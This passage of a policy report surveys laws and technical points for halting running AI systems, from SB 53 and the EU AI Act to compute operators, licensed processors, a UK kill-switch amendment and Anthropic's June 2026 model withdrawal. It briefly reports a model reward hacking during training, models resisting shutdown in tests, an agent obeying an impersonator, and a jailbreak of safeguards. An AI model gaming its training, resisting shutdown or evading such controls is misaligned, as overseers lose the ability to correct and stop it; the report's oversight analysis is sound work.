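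New York did add two requirements that could help in an emergency. A large developer must give the state the names and contact details of three people who can receive inquiries about the law, so officials would know whom to call. It also may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This second rule is only a registration requirement, so a developer with a current statement complies with it regardless of how its model behaves.

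Both states also require large developers to submit summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Internal use matters because a model can cause harm inside a company before any customer has access to it.

Another problem the laws share with SB 1047 is that they cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, although they dropped its $100 million cost minimum. They therefore don't cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. If one of those models deceived Anthropic's staff in the way the laws describe, Anthropic would have no duty to report it. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

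Other state AI laws do not require a shutdown capability either. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires only a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure. A sensible policy for a waterworks would explain how staff can take the AI off the controls and run the pumps themselves, but the Act does not require the waterworks to be able to do this.

Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold personal or emotional conversations with users. Perez found that none of them requires the operator to end a conversation, even when the user is in distress. In 2026, California's legislature considered the PAUSE Act, which would have required an operator to stop a chatbot from replying after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. That bill did not become law either, even though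 it would have stopped only one conversation at a time.

### The companies' own promises

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do give companies' promises some legal force. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. In New York, a company that violates its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a company promised in its framework to shut down a model under certain conditions, it would have to do so.

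The companies have mostly promised something else. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, developers undertook not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently. Perez found the same emphasis in the frameworks of the three leading developers:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) sets out three scenarios for what competitors might be doing. In two of them, the company commits to delay development and deployment "as needed".
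- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) provides for withholding a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable. The company makes this judgment before deployment.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

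None of the three frameworks provides for stopping a model already in use. Google DeepMind's framework comes closest, since it addresses what would happen if someone got around the safeguards on a deployed model, but it does not describe shutting the model down in response.

An episode in August 2026 shows how limited a promised halt can be. OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it. This was a reasonable precaution, and it may have been enough for a model with no outside users. It is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it made the same discovery about a model with millions of users.

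Anthropic has also interrupted its own work. In August 2026 it disclosed that in February it had rolled back part of the training of a model called Mythos Preview, after finding that the model had learned to score well without properly doing its tasks. In April it had frozen some of the environments it used for further training. It had announced neither step at the time. These cases are evidence that developers will accept some delay for safety, though outsiders could not have checked the decisions when they were made.

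Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 requires the company's developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn off individual features, and how long each step would take to reach every endpoint. This is more precise than the word "promptly" in SB 1047. But the standard is written as if these capabilities already exist, and it does not require anyone to build them. Under the standard, discontinuing a system is one of several options when evidence shows that it is unfit for its purpose.

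A published commitment to stop a running model would be useful even though a developer can already switch off any model it serves from its own machines. Customers would know what to prepare for, and the Attorney General would have a standard to enforce. The standard would be weak, though, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

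Europe is a partial exception to Perez's finding, as he notes. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its systemic risks are not acceptable. The promise covers models already on the market, but each signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the newest American pledge on AI, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not mention halting a system.

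### Europe's stop button, postponed

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products put to a particular use, and for the general-purpose models that many of them run on. The stop button described earlier is part of the rules for systems. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, to ensure that the button can halt the system "in a safe state".

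The people with access to the button work for the deployer, the organisation using the system. Under article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed must suspend its use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. This duty is firmer than anything in SB 53 because the deployer has to stop using the system before discussing the problem.

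The Act does not define a safe state. Almost any halt is safe for software that sorts job applications. But if software controls the pressure in a gas network, an abrupt halt could be worse than the original fault, so someone has to decide in advance what should take over. The Act leaves this to the provider's design and instructions.

Perez raises the more basic difficulty that the deployer depends on the provider to know when something is wrong. The provider writes the instructions, and a hospital or bank cannot inspect the underlying model. A suspension also affects only the deployer's own use, so if one hospital discovers a dangerous fault and stops using a system, every other hospital can keep using it until the provider or a regulator acts.

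The duty to build the stop can also fall on a company that does not run the model. If a bank adapts a general-purpose chatbot to assess loan applications, a high-risk use, the bank may become the legal provider of the new system, even though the chatbot's developer still runs the model. The bank can shut down its loan tool but not the model. The developer must give the bank information and technical help, but under the Act this help is mainly for showing that the system meets the rules, not for stopping it.

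None of these duties on providers and deployers applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they will begin on 2 August 2028. EU legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments.

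A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company that buys a high-risk system in 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore run it for years without the stop button.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether some systems are high-risk. Software meant solely to make a process more efficient does not qualify. This spares much harmless software from heavy regulation, but a provider defines its own system's intended purpose and could describe a system that adjusts a plant's machinery as a tool for saving energy.

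### The Commission's power over models

The power that matters most for frontier developers is in article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act. Under it, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus did not change article 93, which went ahead on schedule. The amended timetable in *Entry into Force and Application* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both the power and the fines.

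This is a kind of shutdown order, and unlike SB 1047 it lets public authorities make the decision. However, it covers only the model's availability on the European market. A developer could probably comply by closing its service to European customers while the same model kept running for everyone else and for its own researchers. That would help if the danger was that the model would give Europeans instructions for making a weapon, but it would do much less to stop a model that was attacking computer networks from a data centre in Texas.

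Article 93 also does not require developers to be able to carry out a withdrawal. The stop button requirement applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such, so the Commission could order a withdrawal for which the developer had never prepared. In most cases the developer would still be able to comply, but not if the model was open-weight and people had already downloaded it.

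The Omnibus added a second route by putting the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as the chatbots frontier developers sell under their own names. Systems for critical infrastructure are an exception. The office now has the powers of a market surveillance authority, which include withdrawing or recalling a system. Perez classes these as powers over market availability, but notes that the Act defines recall to include "disabling the use" of a system. The office could therefore reasonably argue that it can have a running product switched off.

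The office may not be able to do so quickly. If a national authority suspects that one of these systems breaks the rules and asks the office to investigate, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Before deciding that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The general procedure for risky systems gives a company up to 15 working days to fix the problem. These periods are sensible for a badly designed product, but an agent spreading through other companies' servers could do most of its damage within the first few days.

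### Emergency powers in Korea and Vietnam

South Korea has had an emergency shutdown power since 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to invoke the power against developers, service providers or users to prevent imminent harm to life or body.

This trigger has an advantage over the American and European ones because a public official can invoke it without waiting for a company to report or admit a problem. But it is narrow, since an agency could use it against an AI system about to poison a water supply but apparently not against one emptying bank accounts, which would not endanger anyone's life or body.

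The law does not say which agency should act, and Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government could work in an emergency. Two agencies might send conflicting requests, or each might assume the other was responding. Companies also do not have to build a shutdown function. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision on funding research into how to implement it. It does let the science minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

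Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, is more orderly. Article 12 applies when a "serious incident" occurs and gives each party a task:

- Developers and providers must promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system, and notify the authorities.
- Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help to resolve it.
- The competent state agencies must receive and verify reports and guide the handling of the incident. When necessary, they may require the system's suspension, recall or reassessment.

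Perez calls this the most complete allocation of responsibility for stopping in any national law he examined. The duty to "guide the handling" of incidents resembles a lead responder's job more closely than anything in SB 53, the RAISE Act or article 93. But Article 12 does not name a single agency or say which company should act first, and it does not require developers to build the means of suspension before an incident occurs.

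Article 12 also requires an incident to have happened already. Systems that were running before the law took effect have a transitional period of 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the responsible authority can have a system suspended or terminated if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has happened. Vietnam therefore temporarily has a broader power to prevent harm from old systems than article 12 gives it over new ones.

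### How Perez counted

In an October 2026 survey of forty AI governance instruments, Perez found seven with a binding stop requirement. They are the EU's AI Act, the two Korean laws, the Vietnamese one, California's AI Transparency Act, and two sets of Chinese rules, one for generative AI services and one for AI that imitates human companionship. Both sets of Chinese rules let regulators suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct violations. The companionship rules also require a provider to limit or stop its service if it discovers a major security threat.

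Perez counted a provision if it gave someone the power to order an interruption, or required someone to carry one out or make one possible. Interrupting a service was enough, so he included California's rule on revoking a customer's licence. He also included enacted laws that did not yet apply. He left out measures that cut off a single user, such as a ban for entering illegal material.

The figure of seven in forty makes stop requirements look somewhat rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are the state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counted separately even though they are similar. At least ten more are voluntary documents, such as company frameworks and the OECD's AI principles, which could not have contained a binding requirement. Without these two groups, the count is seven out of seventeen.

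Perez left out laws that regulate older activities in which people now use AI, such as a Texas law that requires officials to suspend or restrict the authorisation of a self-driving vehicle that is not safe to operate. That law is relevant to whether American officials can ever stop a machine run by AI. But it has little bearing on frontier models, so Perez's narrower list is the better guide to whether legislators have dealt with them.

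His other main result depends less on how he drew up the list. Only three of the forty instruments (the EU's AI Act, Korea's 2020 law and Vietnam's law) provide a way to stop a running AI system, rather than to end a service or licence or take a product off the market. The EU's stop button will not be compulsory until December 2027, and officials will not be able to press it themselves. So only in Korea and Vietnam, among the places surveyed, could a public authority already order a running system to stop under a law written for that purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all based elsewhere, so an order from either country would probably do little more than end the company's service there.

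## Where a running AI system can be stopped, and who controls each point

An order to stop an AI system is useful only if the company that receives it controls something that can stop the system. Perez finds six points where someone could halt an agent: the model's output, the interfaces through which the agent uses tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. Halting the agent at any one of these points leaves something else running.

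### One purchasing agent, stopped six ways

Suppose a hotel group uses an agent to buy supplies. The agent's program runs on a server that the group rents from a cloud company called Alder. To make a decision, the program sends a request to a frontier model that another cloud company, Birch, runs on its own machines under licence from the developer. The program holds the passwords to the group's email, supplier accounts and bank account.

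At 2 p.m., a manager notices that the agent has confused single items with cases and is buying tens of thousands of towels. By then it has sent 30 emails accepting suppliers' quotes, paid for 12 orders and told the bank to make five more payments at midnight. The model has also just instructed the program to pay another supplier $18,000, but the program has not yet done so.

None of the six stops recalls the 30 emails or reverses the 12 payments, and the bank will make the five midnight payments unless someone cancels them. The table shows what else happens if someone stops the agent at only one point.

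| Where the stop happens | Who could do it | The $18,000 payment | The agent's program | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Birch | Goes ahead | Runs without new instructions | Nobody |
| Tool interfaces (bank password only) | Hotel group | Blocked | Runs and may try other routes | Nobody |
| Program's server | Hotel group or Alder | Blocked | Stops, unless something restarts it elsewhere | Nobody |
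| Model's servers | Birch | Goes ahead | Runs without new instructions | Everyone using the model through Birch |
| Birch's processors | Chip maker or regulator, in theory | Goes ahead | Runs without new instructions | Everyone using those processors |
| Power to Birch's data centre | Data centre or electricity company | Goes ahead | Runs without new instructions | Everyone using that data centre |

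**The model's output.** Birch can refuse requests from the hotel group's account without affecting its other customers. This cuts off new instructions from the model, but the program already has the one about the $18,000. If the program was set up with a backup model from another provider, it may switch to that and go on buying. The developer could ask Birch to close the account but may not know the hotel group exists, because the group is Birch's customer.

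The hotel group controls the **tool interfaces** because it gave the purchasing agent its passwords. Revoking the bank password is probably the quickest way to block the $18,000 payment, but Perez notes that a program that loses a tool may retry, use another tool or send the task through a different channel. The agent could still order on credit, or email the accounts department and ask a person to pay. To close every route, the group needs an up-to-date list of everything the agent can use.

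Either the hotel group or Alder can shut down the program's server, which stops the program before it makes the payment. But someone can start the program again on another server, and many companies have software that does this automatically when a server fails. If Alder shut down the server without telling the group, that software might treat the shutdown as a failure and restart the program.

If Birch switches off **the model's servers**, every customer using the model through Birch loses it, but the hotel group's program still makes the payment. This is the wrong way to deal with one agent's mistake. It makes more sense when thousands of agents share a fault in the model. Even then, the developer and any other cloud company offering the model would have to stop their copies too.

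**The processors.** A chip maker or regulator could in theory withhold the processors a model needs. The existing legal tool is export controls, which Perez points out govern who may acquire processors, not what the owner does with them afterwards. Stopping Birch's processors also would not stop the agent's program, which runs at Alder.

**The power supply.** Cutting the power is the least selective way to stop a system. If someone cut the power at Alder instead of Birch, the program would stop, along with the programs of Alder's other customers in the building. A cut by the electricity company may also be slow to take effect, since data centres usually have batteries and generators. Perez warns that a power cut may destroy or corrupt the logs, in which case the hotel group might not know which suppliers the agent had emailed.

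The bank is the only company that can still stop the midnight payments, though it is not on Perez's list. A good response would therefore use several controls in a sensible order. The manager might revoke the bank password, save the program's log, shut down the server and call the bank before midnight. Someone would then have to write to the 30 suppliers, some of whom may already have a binding contract.

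An abrupt stop could also leave the hotels without milk if the agent had cancelled the usual delivery but not yet arranged a new one. Chemical plant operators limit this kind of harm by following a written shutdown sequence. Perez found no AI law that sets out such a sequence, and none in force that covers an agent's servers, processors or power supply.

Whoever receives a stop command also needs to know that it is genuine. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges. Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass. Revoking a password at the bank meets that standard, unlike sending the agent a message to stop.

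The six points may not be enough to stop a group of agents. Perez identifies the channel that OpenAI's agents used to communicate in the July 2026 incident as another place to interrupt them.

### Copies the developer cannot reach

Birch at least runs its copy of the model with the developer's permission and will probably respond if the developer contacts it. Other copies are harder to stop, for different reasons.

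Some customers hold their own copy of the model. A bank, for example, might run one on its own machines to keep its clients' data in-house. The developer knows the bank has this copy, and the contract may require the bank to stop using it on request. But the bank's staff have to shut it down, and they may hesitate if the bank's fraud checks depend on it. Developers could prepare with fairly little effort by keeping an emergency contact for each of these customers and agreeing in advance how quickly the customer must act.

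A thief will not cooperate with a shutdown, and the developer may not know where the stolen copy is running. If nobody noticed the theft, the developer will not know the copy exists.

Most people who hold copies of openly released weights are doing nothing wrong, and many would stop running the model if they learned of a serious danger. But there may be many thousands of them, and the developer has no complete list. The model would remain in use if even a few missed or ignored the warning.

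Most of the available remedies have to be applied before copies of a model spread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what governments would need in order to halt dangerous AI work and rates how ready each technology is. It gives its highest rating to limiting open releases and to giving selected users controlled access to a model. The rating means only that no technological hurdle stands in the way, and does not cover whether a government could win the political argument over open release.

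Developers could also make a leaked model less useful to whoever obtained it by designing it to run only on particular hardware, or to resist further training that would unlock dangerous capabilities. Barnett and colleagues give both measures their lowest rating, which is for technologies without a working prototype. The ratings date from July 2025, and the researchers call them preliminary.

### What compute operators can see and do

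When a developer can't stop a copy of its model, the company that owns the machine running it may be the only one that can. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, developed this idea, proposing that compute operators help secure AI systems, keep records for regulators, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules. SB 1047's duty on compute operators, proposed the same year, would have given them the means to do some of that enforcement.

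An operator knows who pays the bill, how many processors the customer rents and for how long, and can measure how much electricity and network capacity the customer uses. Heim and colleagues argued that such information, much of which operators already have, can show whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the job has used. Barnett and colleagues include a similar technique, classifying jobs from external measurements, among the data-centre controls they consider ready to use.

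These measurements show little about what a model is being used for. A cluster running a stolen model to break into computer networks may look much like one running a customer-service chatbot. The operator could learn more by inspecting the customer's code and data, but many customers have good reasons to forbid this, such as protecting patients' records. Barnett and colleagues give software-based monitoring their lowest readiness rating and warn that it may be easier to subvert than other methods.

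Agents are especially hard for an operator to notice. Alder sees an ordinary rented server exchanging small amounts of data with a bank, some suppliers and Birch, and it can't detect a mistake about towels from its billing records. An agent's program needs little computing power of its own, so a rule meant to catch large training runs would not flag it. If its contract allowed, Birch could learn more by reading the model's inputs and outputs, but to spot the mistake it would still need to know how many towels a hotel group normally buys.

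An operator that is told which customer to cut off can quickly close the account or shut down the rented machines. There is some evidence that companies in this position do intervene. Of the 241 incidents in Perez's data in which the AI system was stopped, infrastructure companies stopped it in 34, and technical mechanisms stopped it in real time in 32.

An operator can stop only its own machines. A customer can spread a job across several operators, or move to a new one after losing an account. The operator also may not know who depends on the customer it is about to cut off.

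Stopping an attack that crosses many companies' systems therefore requires those companies to cooperate, and at present most of that cooperation would be voluntary. Perez's example is the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that register web addresses worked together to contain it. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

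Perez proposes an emergency power for the agency overseeing an AI system. The agency could order compute operators, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry agents' requests to interrupt a specified activity when necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users, expire after a short time unless renewed, and state the conditions for resuming the activity. The affected companies could seek a prompt review. They would also need a plan, in place before the system was used, that bound everyone whose help would be needed to stop it.

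The proposal would solve much of the problem of authority, since an operator could no longer simply decline. It would help less with identifying the activity to be interrupted, which someone must do before an agency can specify it in an order, and which operators often can't do. The order would work best when a victim or developer had already traced the harm to a particular account.

### If a system has spread

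Barnett and colleagues devote an appendix to emergencies, such as an AI system running out of control in a data centre or an attacker using one for a large-scale cyberattack. They list four kinds of measure:

- **Finding the system.** Investigators would have to work out which machines it was running on, for example from the internet addresses it used.
- **Slowing its spread.** Cloud companies, online financial services and websites that offer freelance work could check that their customers are real people. Security teams could look for weaknesses in computer networks before a system exploited them, and governments could ask the public not to cooperate with it.
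- **Shutting it down.** If the system was confined to data centres, this would be "relatively technically straightforward".
- **Limiting the damage.** Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could have automatic safeguards to prevent one failure from setting off others.

How hard the system is to stop depends heavily on how far it has spread. In the researchers' optimistic case, it has reached only a few data centres that investigators can easily find. In their pessimistic case, many copies are running on personal computers or on a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), and finding them all could be "effectively impossible".

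For that situation, the appendix suggests research into drastic measures, including shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyber weapons. The researchers do not know whether these would work. A regional blackout might not, because it would leave copies running in other regions and on any machine with its own power. It would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps, and could easily do more harm than the system it was meant to stop.

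These options make it important to act while a system is still in data centres. Doing so depends on preparations that take time, such as checking customers and recording where the processors are. Barnett and colleagues think governments should start tracking AI hardware soon, because it will get harder the longer they wait.

### Processors that need a renewed licence

Some researchers have proposed building a shutdown mechanism into the processors. Perez describes a 2024 proposal by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for a security module on each processor that would let the processor work only with a periodically renewed licence key. In a similar 2025 design by James Petrie and Aarne, the processor would need periodic authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator.

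Most shutdown proposals require someone to notice a danger and order a stop, whereas licensed processors stop unless someone renews their licence. Perez thinks this partly addresses a weakness in many existing laws, which let a company judge for itself whether its system has become dangerous. But the licence issuer would also need good evidence, and the scheme would add little if the issuer renewed every licence automatically.

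The length of the licence determines how quickly the issuer can stop processors by refusing renewals. If each licence lasted 30 days and renewal dates were spread evenly over the month, half the processors would still be working 15 days after the issuer began refusing all renewals. To be sure of stopping them within an hour, the issuer would have to make licences last an hour at most, but then an hour-long fault in its own systems could shut down every licensed data centre. Longer licences are safer for customers but too slow for most emergencies, so they would be better suited to enforcing a long pause in AI development than to stopping an attack under way.

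The licence system would also attract attackers, since anyone who broke into it could switch off a rival's data centres or keep a forbidden one running. Attackers have targeted safety systems before. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

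Licensed processors are still only an idea. Barnett and colleagues give controls built into processors their lowest readiness rating but consider controls at the data-centre level ready to use. Processors sold before a licensing scheme began would presumably keep working without a licence until their owners replaced them.

### The UK's proposed power over data centres

Members of the UK Parliament have proposed a public power to shut down data centres. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, a government bill, would update Britain's cybersecurity rules and extend them to data centres. In May 2026 the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to add what Computer Weekly called a "kill switch". Sobel worked on it with ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other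 MPs sponsored the amendment, including seven from Labour and two Conservatives.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed the government to make regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre used or deployed. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk covered large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

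The regulations would also have had to require data centre operators to have the equipment to carry out an order and a secure channel for receiving it. Operators would have had to test both in regular emergency exercises, which SB 1047 did not require. After a shutdown, a British data centre would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it could reopen. Perez observes that existing AI laws largely neglect this last stage.

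The amendment would have required the minister, within seven days of giving an order, to report the reasons to Parliament and try to arrange a debate. If officials closed premises or turned off systems because an operator had broken the preparation rules, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the action or order compensation.

The drafting had weaknesses, however. The amendment made it an offence to break the preparation rules, but did not expressly make it an offence to ignore a shutdown order. An operator that held every drill and then refused to shut down might therefore have committed no offence, unless the regulations made refusal one. The amendment also did not require the minister to consider what else a data centre was running. Shutting down a data centre to stop an AI model would also stop any hospital records or payroll systems it hosted.

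A more serious problem was that the definition of "used or deployed" covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. Read strictly, it would not cover a stolen model run by a few criminals in a London data centre. Compute operators' powers are most valuable in such cases, because the developer cannot access the copy.

The House of Commons did not add the amendment to the Bill. MPs debated it with many others on 16 June 2026, and Sobel spoke about the importance of data centres (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). They voted on only three amendments that day, all from other members, and rejected all three (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The Bill went to the House of Lords the next day (MLex, *UK cyber bill document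 sets out proposed changes to NIS framework*, 2026).

In the same debate, other MPs described kill switches as a threat. One, the chair of Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy, said that Norway and Denmark had found such switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which could have let someone disable their public transport. Sobel's switch differs in that Britain's own government would have controlled it. But the amendment's secure channel would still have needed very strong security, because an attacker who could imitate the minister could have shut down a data centre.

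Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding proposed the clause again in the House of Lords, in a stronger form. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows it among the amendments tabled by 26 August 2026. The new version would cover any AI system "operating from data centres", including the stolen model. It would also extend the preparation duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, so a frontier developer with many British users would have to be able to obey a shutdown order and practise doing so. Breaking these rules could be punished with up to two years in prison.

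This version combines a shutdown duty with a power to order a shutdown, and applies both to the companies that deploy the models and to those that own the machines. But a British minister could enforce an order against a data centre in London much more easily than one in Texas. In the revised text, the peers also inserted a new subsection on penalties without updating the cross-references after it, so the duty to tell a company about its right to go to the High Court now refers to the wrong subsection.

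The government may soon gain a power that overlaps with this one. Part 4 of the Bill would let a minister direct regulated companies on national security grounds, using powers that an MP called "far-reaching" in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). A minister might try to use them to have an AI system stopped. The peers' clause would make such an order easier to carry out by adding the equipment, the secure channel and the drills.

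## How two Anthropic models were taken offline on a government directive (June 2026)

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two AI models worldwide, three days after releasing them, because the US Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to them. The department had no general power to halt a model, so it used export controls.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested those safeguards for thousands of hours.

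### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

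Accounts of Friday differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan report that officials offered a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. It is unclear how much warning Anthropic had, or whether a quick fix would have satisfied the government.

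Both models were still running when the 90 minutes ended. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the controls, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. The company posted a notice of suspension at 8:50 p.m., according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

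Anthropic could presumably have switched the models off at any point that afternoon, but it did so only after officials replaced a phone demand with a legal order. It then took about three and a half hours. The technical work may have taken much less, because Anthropic's executives were still arguing with officials after learning that controls were coming.

### What the letter ordered

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). A foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to such a person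 inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer working at Anthropic's offices.

The letter did not require Anthropic to stop running the models. The company could lawfully have kept serving American users in the United States and letting American staff use the models internally. But it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A full shutdown under SB 1047 would have gone further, because it also covered training and the developer's internal copies.

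Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
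- A separate regulation allows the bureau to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user in Paris who asks Fable 5 a question receives text, while the model's weights stay in the data centre. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

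In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished three things the government might be controlling. The model's weights fit export law best, but a control on them would affect only Anthropic staff, because ordinary users never receive them. The model's outputs might also qualify, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could be such information. A ban on all foreign access is the hardest to justify. The government would have to defend it as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous outputs. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least "facially plausible".

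Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. It argues that the order named the models rather than any particular outputs, and that the bureau has said potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. If enough answers let a foreign laboratory copy some of what Fable 5 can do, access does transfer technology. The essay answers that engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover finished programs.

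Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left a court little reason to settle the question.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk of foreign military intelligence services using the models. Officials and their allies made a fuller case elsewhere. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. By this account, the government acted reluctantly against a company that put a consumer product before safety. Anthropic's own warnings supported the government's case. The company had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, so a failure of Fable 5's safeguards could have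 made their capabilities available to anyone.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the June order. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked that access without needing a threat.

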